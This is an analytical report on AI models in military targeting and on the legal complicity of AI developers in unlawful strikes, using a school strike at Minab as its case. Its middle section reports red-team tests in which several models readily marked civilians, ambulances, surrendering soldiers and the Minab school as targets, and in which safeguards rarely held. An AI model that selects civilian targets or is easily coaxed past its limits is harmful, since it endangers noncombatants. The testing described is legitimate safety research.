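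The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that Amodei could not know whether the military had obeyed the principle if he did not know how it had used the model. The objection is partly fair. Amodei hedged with "I think", and he had some grounds for his view, because Pentagon policy requires humans to select targets and Cooper had said publicly that they did. But both are the customer's assurances, which Anthropic had no means of checking.

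Amodei's answer interprets the red line correctly, since an officer's approval satisfies the ban whether the building is a barracks or a school. He also used Minab to illustrate why the human decision matters so much. But by his own account, a human made the decision at Minab, and the school was still hit.

Asked whether he was comfortable with Claude helping the military to hit more targets and kill people faster, Amodei said he supported a more effective military because strength deters wars, and gave the defence of Ukraine and Taiwan as reasons. He also said that policy belonged with military decision makers. He was uncertain about particular strikes but did not claim to be unaware of the general use. Whether such general knowledge is enough for complicity is a separate legal question.

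### What models do when asked for targets

In the autumn of 2026, two sets of tests measured how well and how readily models do this kind of work. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published in November by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, tested how willing commercial models were to do it. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, who wrote the paper, tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

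The experiments used three settings. In the first, models marked targets in pictures from attack and observation drones over a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers and armoured vehicles alongside civilians, journalists and ambulances. In the second, a model surveyed a battlefield by drone and reported whether it could see people. A strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw the aftermath. The third used real satellite images of Minab, taken in 2024 and 2025, before the strike there.

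About half the models identified targets as soon as the researchers asked, according to Terrill's (2026) summary of the results, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*. In the drone test, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each selected at least one target 71% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Wilkins, 2026, *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*). The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In the survey, most carried on after seeing casualties.

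When asked plainly, Opus 5.5 marked the school at Minab as a target in 69% of 32 trials, while three OpenAI models never did. Refusals were weak, however, and Vals judged every frontier model's safeguards insufficient. No classifier, or automatic filter, ever blocked a request, so any resistance came from the models themselves.

Jaff and Ozerov did not ask the models to decide on a strike, which they say models typically refuse to do. If so, the models' training sets the limit in much the same place as the companies' red lines, at the final decision to strike. Anthropic's public rules set it much earlier. Anthropic told TechCrunch that the tested examples broke those rules and that it was developing more safeguards, while OpenAI said it was working on changes to how its models handle drones.

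The Vals study did not measure how accurate the models' targeting was, whether the results complied with the law of armed conflict, or how the models would perform in a deployed weapon or in real US military work. Most of the drone scenes were computer-generated. At the time, general-purpose models were also too slow to be practical for live targeting and too large for a drone's onboard computer. The results therefore do not show how a military version of Claude behaved in February.

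Anthropic had tested models' ability, rather than their willingness, two months earlier. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) covers the first two steps of the kill chain, find and fix, and the writing of flight software for armed drones. In one task, models had to work out which simulated social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical sample ran to 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced its full assessment in about 11 minutes. In another test, the same model located 6,000 photographs with a median error of 37 km. The best human players of a similar game, using different pictures, have a median error of 151 km.

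The drone results were more uneven. Claude Opus 5 wrote guidance software that hit a brightly coloured parked car in 80% of simulated launches, but its hit rate across all nine settings was 20%. No model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle. Anthropic acknowledged that much of the data was simulated. It also had not measured how much the models add to what a military or an armed group can already do, or tested the task of pinpointing a target on a battlefield in near real time.

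Anthropic published these results as a warning about misuse and said it had added classifiers to block requests related to weapons development. Vals met no such filter in November, perhaps because it asked the model to find targets in pictures, not to design weapons. The report also concludes that for some military and intelligence tasks, models can now do what only "scarce, highly-trained human experts" could do before, which makes it hard for Anthropic to treat the earlier steps as minor.

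### Whether human approval is a real check

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a human, whereas an autonomous weapon needs no such decision. The same software can find and rank the targets in both, a point Vals made about the target information its models supplied. The two therefore differ in what the human adds. To catch a mistake like the one at Minab, a reviewer needs enough time and, more importantly, a source of information that doesn't contain the mistake.

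Some Israeli soldiers in Gaza reportedly had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000, according to Shoker and Dorsey in *Testing the Limits*. Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a professor of international law, argue that such systems keep humans in control in name only. The 20-second figure is second-hand and concerns some soldiers in another army's campaign.

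The American procedure has more stages. A former senior defence official told the Post that staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a three-star commander usually approves it. Several people may have looked at the Minab target before the strike, but if they all relied on the same outdated database entry, the extra reviews would have done little to catch the error.

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a system's output without checking it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that Maven's design encourages this, because a clean interface hides how many layers of processing lie behind a recommendation and how old the data is. An officer who sees a ranked list of targets then approves it instead of questioning the underlying intelligence. This mechanism is plausible, but Woodcock and Dorsey do not measure how often officers defer or how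 many errors they miss when they do. Shoker and Dorsey complain that developers don't measure it either, since they test the model alone and not together with an officer under pressure. The Vals and Anthropic tests didn't include a human reviewer either.

Supporters of these systems say they give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such software his staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and about 3% analysing it. CSIS claims that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It also cites an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The exercises are good evidence of speed. Whether judgment suffered depends partly on what the rest of the larger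 cell did. If they mostly moved data between machines, the military lost little by doing without them, but some may also have noticed mistakes.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told a Stanford workshop that "Type A" personalities in the military may use the time AI saves to make more decisions rather than better ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp".

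The stronger claim for these tools is that they spare civilians by making strikes more precise. The Pentagon says it has built a map layer for Maven that shows civilian surroundings, and that the layer and an AI assistant together cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified this, and that faster validation is not necessarily accurate. Shabibi, in an investigation published with Airwars, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Airwars has documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, but judging AI's effect on that total would require an estimate of how many would have died in a similar campaign without it.

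Precision can also mean either that a weapon hits the point it was aimed at or that the point was a lawful target. Preliminary findings suggest that the Minab strike was precise in the first sense, hitting the coordinates it was given, but those coordinates were wrong. Better weapon guidance would not have saved the school, though checking a recent satellite image might have. In the Vals test, Opus 5.5 had such images and still usually marked the school.

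## The crime assisted and how much help is enough

The strike on the school at Minab killed more than 150 people, and the US military's preliminary finding was that it was a mistake. A person can be an accomplice only if someone else committed a crime, so a court would first have to decide whether the people behind such a strike committed one. If so, it would then have to decide how much the accused had helped, and courts have disagreed since the 1990s about how much help is enough.

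### When a strike on civilians is a crime

The laws of war allow some attacks in which civilians die. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), it is a war crime to intentionally attack civilians or civilian buildings such as schools. It is also a war crime to attack a lawful target knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who bombs an ammunition depot and kills its two cleaners has probably committed no crime, but one who destroys an apartment block full of residents to kill a single junior fighter may have.

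Each of these crimes has a mental element, which under the Rome Statute is intent and knowledge by default. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, so an officer who attacks a school believing it is a barracks lacks the intent to attack a school. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, apply this reasoning to an officer misled by faulty AI intelligence, and suggest that the issue is whether relying on it was a reasonable mistake of fact. The statute is more lenient, because even an unreasonable mistake excuses the officer if it removes the mental element. A careless officer may therefore escape conviction, although judges are less likely to believe that he made a far-fetched mistake.

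The law is less settled when the officer is reckless, meaning he sees a real risk that the building is a school and attacks anyway. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026), a University of Essex study, describes how the sources disagree. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes it a grave breach to attack civilians wilfully, and under the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, that includes a person who is unsure of a result but accepts that it may happen. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court, took the same view when it convicted Stanislav Galić, whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The Rome Statute, however, excludes recklessness by default. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that countries can set a mental element lower than intent, so national law may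 differ again.

Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has previously mistaken civilians for fighters, dismisses the warnings and deploys it in a city, where it destroys a school. Under the ICTY's approach, the general could be guilty of a war crime. At the ICC, a prosecutor would probably have to prove that the general was aware such a strike would happen in the ordinary course of events, and a few earlier errors may not be enough to prove this.

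At Minab, an analyst's identification of the school reportedly never reached the people who developed the targets. A criminal court cannot convict someone by combining one person's knowledge with another person's order. Recklessness might cover an officer who knew that the records had gone unreviewed for years and approved the target without looking at a recent image, but nobody has publicly identified such an officer.

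A known error rate makes the problem worse. According to Scharf and Bazzy, the Israeli military began using Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants, on a wide scale once its accuracy reached 90%. At that rate, the reported Gaza list of 37,000 people would contain about 3,700 wrong names. An officer who approves one name can believe it is probably right, but a commander who approves the whole list can be almost certain that some names are wrong, without knowing which. It is unsettled whether near-certainty that the list contains errors amounts to intent in any single strike.

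Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argues that the law already treats honest targeting mistakes as non-criminal accidents, so autonomous weapons would create an accountability problem only if they made more such mistakes than soldiers do. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that calling something a "mistake" often hides failures of the whole system. The officer who prepares a target can blame the commander's demands, the commander can blame the intelligence, and everyone involved can feel innocent. This is a good description of how a military might avoid learning from a strike like Minab, but it is an argument for changing the law. Under current law, a failure spread over many people may involve no crime.

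### If nobody had a guilty mind

Aiding and abetting is a legal form of complicity that involves helping or encouraging a crime. Coco explains that the help must result in a crime. If everyone who ordered the strike made an honest mistake, they would have committed no crime, so the developer's staff would not be complicit.

In 2004 the ICTY's appeal judges convicted the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić of aiding and abetting the genocide at Srebrenica, and held that such a conviction is possible even if no court has tried or identified the individual killers. A prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody committed the crime with the necessary intent.

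The Rome Statute also covers committing a crime through another person, whether or not that person is guilty. An engineer who knows that a set of coordinates belongs to a school and gives them to an officer who doesn't know would therefore be a perpetrator. Coco's example is a cyber specialist who corrupts an enemy's training data so that its weapons strike hospitals. Coco would treat the specialist as a direct perpetrator, because he considers an AI system a tool and not a person. Nothing in the public record suggests that an AI company has done anything like this.

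A developer can be an accomplice only if a human commits a crime. If a fully autonomous system carried out an unlawful attack and nobody who built or deployed it had a guilty mind, there would be no crime to assist. Anthropic and OpenAI insist on human judgment over the use of force. Human approval makes it easier to say that the developer did not make the decision, but it also puts a person in the process who can commit a crime that the developer could be assisting.

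### Substantial effect

The modern law on how much help is enough begins with two ICTY cases. In 1997, trial judges convicted Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who had taken part in attacks on Muslim villagers and beaten camp prisoners. Some of the counts were for aiding and abetting, which no international court had used since the trials after the Second World War. The judges required that the help have a substantial effect on the crime.

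Anto Furundžija commanded a special unit of Bosnian Croat forces. He continued interrogating a detainee while another man raped her, and in 1998 the ICTY convicted him of aiding and abetting, though he had not touched her. The judges held that his presence and questions were substantial help. They also held that a person can be an accomplice even if the crime would have happened without their help. His total sentence of ten years also covered a conviction for torture.

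Neither judgment explained precisely what "substantial" means. *Foreign Assistance Complicity* (Greenawalt, 2016), a study of when aid to armed groups becomes a crime, found that many later judgments did not define the word at all. One trial chamber asked whether the help made the crime "possible or at least easier", a test much easier to meet than that of another chamber, which asked whether the crime would have been "substantially less likely" without the help.

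Greenawalt, a law professor at Pace University in New York, proposes several considerations to guide judges. The amount of help matters, as does how closely it fits the crime. Someone who tells a burglar how to disable a particular alarm helps more than someone who gives him directions he could have found on his phone. The accused's position also matters. After the Second World War, a British military court tried three men from the firm that supplied Zyklon B, the gas used at Auschwitz. The judge advocate told the court to consider whether the firm's technician could influence or prevent the deliveries. The court acquitted him but convicted the owner and his deputy. At an AI company, the same reasoning would implicate the executives who approve a military contract before the engineers who fix bugs in the software.

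Coco notes that the contribution may be remote from the crime in both place and time, so a developer who builds a weapon system could be responsible for a crime that somebody else commits with it years later on another continent.

### Specific direction

Momčilo Perišić was the top officer of the Yugoslav Army while Bosnian Serb forces besieged Sarajevo and massacred thousands at Srebrenica. From Belgrade he sent those forces weapons, ammunition, fuel and trainers, arranged for their salaries to be paid, and transferred more than 7,000 officers to them. The ICTY's trial judges found that he knew about the crimes and sentenced him to 27 years. In February 2013 the appeal judges acquitted him of aiding and abetting them. They reasoned that the Bosnian Serb army was also fighting an ordinary war, and that the prosecution had to prove that help given from a distance was "specifically directed"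 at the crimes.

Seven months later, the appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected the specific direction requirement and upheld the conviction and 50-year sentence of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia. Taylor had given rebels in Sierra Leone weapons, supplies and operational support while they committed atrocities. In January 2014 a different panel of the ICTY's own appeal judges also rejected the requirement, in *Šainović*. Vladimir Lazarević, a general whose troops took part in driving Albanians out of Kosovo in 1999, remained guilty of aiding and abetting, with a sentence of 14 years. In December 2015 another ICTY appeal panel overturned the acquittal of two Serbian security officials because the trial judges had relied on *Perišić*.

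Most of the later authority is therefore against requiring specific direction, but the *Perišić* judges' reason for adopting the requirement still applies. Heller, whom Greenawalt quotes, argues that without it nobody could safely help an organisation that does both lawful and unlawful things, however hard they tried to prevent the unlawful ones. On this argument, Britain and the CIA would have been accomplices to every crime committed by the Syrian rebels they armed. Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, objects that the requirement makes it practically impossible to convict a leader who assists mass atrocities from a distance, unless he leaves conclusive evidence.

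Greenawalt tries to satisfy both by considering direction as part of whether the help was substantial. Aid is more substantial if much of it goes to crime, if the recipient depends on it and if the giver takes no precautions. A programme that arms only moderate rebels and trains them in the laws of war would then differ from one that arms known killers without any checks, even if some weapons are certain to reach people who will misuse them in both cases. This seems the most sensible reading, although Greenawalt admits that it leaves people much less certain in advance about what is criminal.

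A developer that supports an army's lawful operations would be fairly safe under *Perišić*. It would be less safe under *Taylor* and *Šainović*, but the principals in those cases were committing crimes systematically. Scattered unlawful strikes in a mostly lawful campaign would be a much weaker basis for a conviction.

### The threshold at the International Criminal Court

The ICC may require less help than the ICTY did. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists" in a crime for the purpose of facilitating it, and does not mention a substantial effect. In the leading case, *Bemba et al.*, former Congolese vice-president Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates corrupted defence witnesses while he was on trial for war crimes. One associate, Fidèle Babala, arranged payments of a few hundred dollars to relatives of two witnesses.

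In October 2016 the trial judges convicted Babala of assisting, holding that the article sets no minimum level of help, as long as the help furthered, advanced or facilitated the offence. In March 2017 they sentenced him to six months, which he had already served. The appeal judges upheld his conviction in 2018, but said that whether the help must have had any effect depends on the facts of each case.

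How far this applies to war crimes is uncertain. Coco describes the ICC's case law as less clear than the older tribunals' and cites scholars who would read the "substantial" requirement into the article. If the lower threshold holds, a model that only sorted the messages that led to an unlawful strike might be enough help, and liability would depend almost entirely on the mental element.

A neighbouring provision, Article 25(3)(d), covers contributing "in any other way" to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. In 2014 the ICC used it to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had helped to arm the men who attacked the village of Bogoro, and sentenced him to 12 years. His judges required a significant contribution, but another chamber had accepted one that was "less than substantial", and an appeal judge thought there should be no minimum. According to Greenawalt,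 a literal reading would criminalise merchants who sell food and water to an armed group. For an AI company, the common-purpose requirement is probably the more important limit, since an army at war is not a criminal group merely because some of its members commit crimes.

### The American civil test

American judges have developed a separate test for suits for damages, which comes from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington. Bernard Welch, a professional burglar, shot and killed a doctor, Michael Halberstam, during a break-in. Linda Hamilton had lived with Welch for five years, kept his accounts and typed the letters he used to sell stolen goods. She was not at the scene and had not planned or known of the killing, but the court held her liable for about $5.7 million.

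The court required three elements. The person the defendant helps must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury. The defendant must be generally aware, when helping, of playing a role in an overall illegal activity. The defendant must also knowingly and substantially assist the wrongful act. The court listed six factors for deciding whether help is substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind and how long the help lasted. Hamilton was liable for a death she knew nothing about because violence is a foreseeable result of burglary.

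The Supreme Court narrowed the test in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's night in 2017, and the family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for hosting the group's content and recommending it to users. In 2023 the justices unanimously rejected the claim. They reasoned that a defendant who gave little help must have been more deliberately involved to be liable, while one who gave a great deal may need less deliberate involvement. The companies had treated the Islamic State like their billion other users and had done nothing special for the attack. The Court left open the possibility that a supplier could be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something especially dangerous to a known terrorist group.

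*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) applied similar reasoning to a physical product. Mexico sued American gun makers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. The Court, again unanimous, dismissed the suit. Mexico had not tied the companies to particular illegal sales, and they sold to suspect dealers on the same terms as to honest ones. Failing to police the dealers more strictly was at most indifference. Although the suit was for damages, the Court drew on criminal law, which requires an accomplice to take part in the crime as something he wants to succeed.

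In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had kept mailing morphine to a small-town doctor in quantities far beyond what any lawful practice could use. The wholesaler's catalogue was open to every doctor, but its dealings with this one went beyond ordinary selling.

### Two suppliers compared

Suppose a commander commits a crime by ordering a strike on a building they know is a school, and an AI model helped put the building on the target list. In one version, the supplier offers its model to everyone on the same terms, and an analyst used an ordinary account for the work without telling the company. In the other, the supplier adapted its model for a classified targeting system and has staff who keep it running.

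| *Halberstam* factor | Linda Hamilton | Same model for everyone | Model adapted for targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act assisted | Burglary, which needs someone to sell the loot | Mostly lawful office work | Strikes, which need someone to find targets |
| Amount of help | Accounts and letters for the whole business | A tiny part of a very large service | Possibly central to the choice of target |
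| Presence | Not at the scene | None | None, though support staff may be on call |
| Relationship | Shared a home and a business | An anonymous subscriber | A negotiated contract with a known customer |
| State of mind | Knew the business was illegal | Unaware of the use | Knows of the targeting, perhaps not of any crime |
| Duration | Five years | As long as the subscription | Months or years of support |

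The general supplier is in much the same position as Twitter. It might also have a defence under the ICTY's test, because supplying a generic tool that anyone can buy is usually a less substantial contribution. Greenawalt contrasts a shop assistant who sells a screwdriver with a person who hands over a live grenade at the moment the killer needs it. But general-purpose supply isn't a complete defence. Zyklon B was a commercial pesticide with a lawful use, and the men who sold it to the SS were hanged because the court found they knew what the SS was doing with it.

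The supplier of an adapted system fares worse on nearly every factor. Its help fits the task, and it deliberately chose to help this customer. Its help also continues after the sale. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, predicts that suppliers will have to constantly monitor, update and refine many military AI products while they are in use. It also predicts that some armed forces will need the supplier's advice because they don't fully understand what they have bought. Each update is a new act of help. If a supplier learns in March that its system has been marking schools as targets and sends a routine update in April that leaves the fault in place, the update is much harder to excuse than the original sale.

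Even so, the supplier would not necessarily lose in court. Hamilton helped a wholly illegal business, while most military strikes are presumably lawful. A court that followed *Perišić* would probably acquit the supplier's executives because they had directed their help to the war effort in general. It might convict them if they had adapted the system to serve the crime, for example by switching off the no-strike list at the customer's request.

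Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the supplier that adapts its product for the buyer. Anthropic made a special version of Claude for national security users, and OpenAI's contract has it supply engineers who hold security clearances. Google reportedly has to help adjust its filters on request, which suggests it is closer to this kind of supplier too. Too little of xAI's contract is public to place it. In the Iran war, Palantir, which built the targeting system and put Claude inside it, fits this description best.

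Greenawalt argues that a serious effort to prevent misuse should help clear an accused supplier, even if some misuse is bound to get through. For example, the supplier could make further help conditional on the recipient punishing its own crimes. The effort has to be real, but Bechrakis, in *Code of War*, doubts that outsiders can tell whether AI companies' safeguards work in practice or exist mainly on paper, because nobody can see how the companies train the systems or whether a customer can override the limits.

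### The replaceable supplier

A developer might argue that its help made no difference, because the Pentagon would have bought the same thing elsewhere. Defense Secretary Hegseth made a similar point to Anthropic in February, when he said he had other vendors.

This fails as a complete defence under every test described here. The *Furundžija* judges rejected the idea that a crime must depend on the accomplice's help, and national courts have long said the same. In 1894, the Supreme Court of Alabama removed a judge, John Tally, from office for his part in a murder. Tally knew that his brothers-in-law were riding after a man to kill him, and when someone telegraphed a warning, Tally told the telegraph operator not to deliver it. The court held that it was enough if Tally had made the killing easier, even if the man would in all probability have died anyway. The philosopher of law Michael Moore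 gives an example, cited by Greenawalt, in which two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. It would be strange to say that neither fire destroyed the house just because neither was necessary.

The rule is a good one because, if replaceability were a defence, each of four equally capable AI companies could argue that any of the other three could have given the same help, and nobody would be responsible even though one of them had certainly given it.

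Replaceability can still affect how substantial the help was. Giving a burglar directions counts for little if he could have found them on his phone. A court that asked whether the crime was "substantially less likely" without the accused's help would have to consider what the principal would have used instead. The argument from replaceability is strongest for a standard chatbot and weakest for a system that took months to install and certify. When the Iran war began, the Pentagon had only just signed its contract with xAI, and the contract alone did not provide a working replacement for Claude inside Maven.

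### Faster targeting as a contribution

Critics often say the speed itself is the harm. In June 2026 a group of organisations and individuals said in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* that AI in military kill chains was increasing the speed and scale of assaults and risked facilitating violations of international law.

The argument that a model increases the number of unlawful strikes is too broad to establish criminal complicity. If a model lets an army strike ten times as many targets, and one strike in a hundred is unlawful, there will be ten times as many unlawful strikes. Greenawalt considers a comparable case, in which a head of state sends troops to defend an invaded ally and is virtually certain that a few of them will commit war crimes. The crimes would not have happened without her decision, yet nobody would convict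 her of them if she did her best to prevent them. A model that speeds up every strike, lawful or not, contributes to the unlawful ones in the same general way.

The other version is that speed reduces checking. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* argues that speed, system error and cognitive bias can distort human oversight. Bo thinks people rushing through an AI's recommendations may create even more potential for error than an autonomous weapon does, because of the speed and scale. This is a more specific contribution, because the tool weakens the check that should have identified the school.

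An officer who had no time to check has usually made a mistake, and a mistake is not normally a crime that anyone can assist. The argument therefore works only if recklessness is enough for the crime, and if a commander knew that the pace was too fast for proper checks and kept it up. On the ICTY's approach, such a commander might be a principal, and the supplier of the speed might then be an accomplice. The argument is much weaker under the Rome Statute's default. Speed could also assist a deliberate crime, such as a campaign against civilians that needed thousands of addresses quickly, and the supplier could not then argue that the crime was only a mistake.

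The evidence that faster targeting has caused more civilian deaths is suggestive at best. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced it. The rise may have other causes, such as a change in the number of strikes or in the rules for approving them, but it does count against the claim that the tool made strikes safer. A court, however, would need to know whether the software contributed to a particular unlawful strike, which a trend cannot show.

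### Where writers on AI and war crimes disagree

Most of these writers think existing law can reach some developers, but they disagree about how broadly it has to be read to do so. Hassan and Osman are the most confident, arguing in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility* that people who facilitate crimes by autonomous weapons are "highly likely" to be responsible under Article 25(3)(c) for providing the means. That seems too strong for an ordinary supplier, because the article requires purpose.

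Coco is more cautious. A technology supplier that knowingly provides or maintains an AI system for a client who intends to use it for crime may fall under Article 25(3)(d). But the provision requires a "group of persons", meaning identifiable humans with a shared purpose, and there may be no such group when a highly autonomous system acts without clear human direction. Coco also doubts a proposal to use joint criminal enterprise, an ICTY doctrine that can make members of a criminal plan responsible for foreseeable crimes outside it. Developers who finished their work years earlier rarely share such a plan with the officers who use the product.

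Scharf and Bazzy want judges to go further without waiting for a new treaty. They propose treating a decision-support system as a "digital co-perpetrator", in effect an unindicted member of the group that committed the crime. Its accessories would be the humans who knowingly contributed to it, including programmers, procurement officers and commanders. They rely on *Katanga* because the defendant supplied the means for an attack but did not carry it out himself. They also think their approach would give developers less reason to stay ignorant of how their systems work.

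The proposal is attractive because it traces the help back to the people who gave it. But Katanga assisted men who intended to attack a village, and software has no intent. If the officers were honestly mistaken, calling the software a co-perpetrator does not supply a principal with criminal intent. Scharf and Bazzy also reject strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, and criticise the broadest form of joint criminal enterprise for accepting something close to negligence. Yet they would extend accessory liability to people who "knew or should have known" that their work enabled a system without proper safeguards, and "should have known" is a negligence standard.

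Some writers would change the law more openly. Swart (2023), in *Constructing “Electronic Liability” for International Crimes*, argues that the law should allow machines themselves to be held liable. Coco objects that a machine cannot form intent or experience punishment. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls for rules based on more than individual human intent. Bechrakis would keep the existing doctrines but apply them to design choices made long before combat, so that courts consider more than the final act.

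In May 2025, Bo noted that no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system. The nearest comparison Bo found was aviation, where automated systems gradually took over control of the aircraft but pilots remained responsible for accidents. If war crimes trials follow the same pattern, prosecutors will charge the officer who approved the target, not the supplier.

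## What an accomplice must know or intend

If an officer commits a crime with the help of an AI model, the people who supplied the model are accomplices only if they had the required state of mind. What courts require varies widely. In a negligence suit, it can be enough that a company should have known about a danger, whereas an American prosecutor usually has to prove that an accomplice wanted the crime to succeed. Most suppliers who end up in court fall between these standards, because they knew something about what a customer was doing and mainly wanted to be paid.

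### From negligence to purpose

Suppose a commander is deliberately attacking schools, and a developer's model helps find them. The table shows what the executive in charge of the contract might have known or wanted, from the weakest mental element to the strongest.

| Mental element | The executive's state of mind | Where it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Should have known | Never thought about attacks on schools, though a careful executive would have | Negligence suits, and military commanders at the ICC |
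| Awareness of a risk | Realised the commander might attack schools, and supplied the model anyway | Some murder laws, and crimes outside a joint criminal plan at the ICTY |
| Wilful blindness | Thought the commander probably was attacking schools, and took steps not to find out | US courts, which treat it as knowledge |
| Knowledge | Knew the model was helping the attacks, without wanting them | Accomplices at the ICTY and the Special Court for Sierra Leone, and group crimes at the ICC |
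| Purpose | Supplied the model in order to help the attacks | Accomplices in US federal criminal law and, on most readings, at the ICC |

The American civil test from *Halberstam* combines two of these levels, requiring both general awareness of the illegal activity and knowing help.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the ICC can convict a military commander who should have known that troops under his control were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to stop them. The rule is sensible for a commander, who can give the troops orders. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt command responsibility to decision-support systems too, but a software engineer has no authority over the officers who use the product.

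Under the broadest form of joint criminal enterprise, someone who shares a criminal plan can be liable for a crime outside it if they knew of the risk and willingly took it. Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, favours this route because programmers have little reason to corrupt a weapon deliberately and rarely aim their work at a particular war crime. Winter bases the second reason on a 1999 appeal judgment in *Tadić*, which described an accomplice's acts as "specifically directed" at the crime. Later judges mostly rejected that requirement, so ordinary aiding and abetting may be more useful against developers than Winter allows. Joint criminal enterprise also requires a shared criminal plan, and Coco points out that developers rarely have one with the officers who use their product.

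### Knowledge at the tribunals

The trials after the Second World War and the international tribunals set up in the 1990s and 2000s required an accomplice to have acted knowingly. *Corporate Complicity in International Criminal Law* (Aksenova, 2021) summarises their standard as "knowingly providing substantial assistance" to the person who commits the crime. The accomplice does not have to share that person's aims.

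The case of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, illustrates the difference. The trial judges convicted him as a perpetrator of the genocide at Srebrenica. The appeal judges found that he knew other commanders intended genocide and were using his troops to carry it out, but they did not find that he intended it himself. So they convicted him of aiding and abetting instead and reduced his sentence from 46 years to 35.

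The *Furundžija* judges held that it is enough for an accomplice to be aware that the principal will probably commit one of several crimes, without knowing which, provided that he then commits one of them. But the accomplice must know the essential elements of the crime, including the principal's state of mind. Someone who lends trucks to a militia is an accomplice if he knows that it means either to burn a village or to deport the villagers, and it then does either, but not if he knows only that it is fighting a war.

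An accomplice must know the principal's state of mind, which makes it hard to convict a developer's staff. An executive may learn from the news that a missile hit a school without knowing whether the strike was a crime or a mistake.

Public information can still help prove knowledge if it reached the accused. The judges in Charles Taylor's case found that he knew about the atrocities in Sierra Leone, partly because his national security adviser gave him daily briefings that covered press reports.

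### The sale of Zyklon B

The best-known case about a supplier's knowledge is the trial of Bruno Tesch. He owned Tesch & Stabenow, a Hamburg firm that fumigated buildings and sold Zyklon B, a pesticide that released hydrogen cyanide, along with the equipment for using it. The firm did not make Zyklon B but had the exclusive right to sell it east of the Elbe. The concentration camps had a genuine use for it as a pesticide, because lice spread typhus there.

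In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the technician Joachim Drosihn. Prosecutors charged them with supplying gas for killing Allied nationals in the camps, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". The charge therefore required that they knew about the killing, but not that they wanted the prisoners to die. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told it to decide whether the SS had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, whether the firm had supplied the gas, and whether the accused knew what the gas was for. The main dispute was over the last question, as the defence argued that the accused thought the camps were using the gas on vermin.

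A former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a business trip. As Sehm remembered it, German officers had complained that burying the Jews they shot was unhygienic, and Tesch had suggested gassing them like vermin. Tesch denied this, and nobody produced the report. A stenographer testified that after a trip to Berlin, Tesch had told her the gas was killing people. She said he had seemed as shocked as she was.

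The prosecution had no such direct evidence against Weinbacher. But Tesch travelled about 200 days a year, and Weinbacher ran the business while he was away. The judge advocate left the court to decide whether a competent manager in that position could have failed to know what the owner knew. Drosihn had no say in sales, and the judge advocate advised that he could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he had no influence over the deliveries.

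The court acquitted Drosihn and sentenced the other two to death, and the British hanged them in May. The court gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether it believed Sehm, whose account implies that Tesch was an instigator, or only the stenographer, according to whom Tesch knew about the killing and kept selling. Most later lawyers treat the case as authority for the knowledge standard. Dutch courts similarly based their conviction of the trader Frans van Anraat on what he knew about Iraq's use of a chemical he sold.

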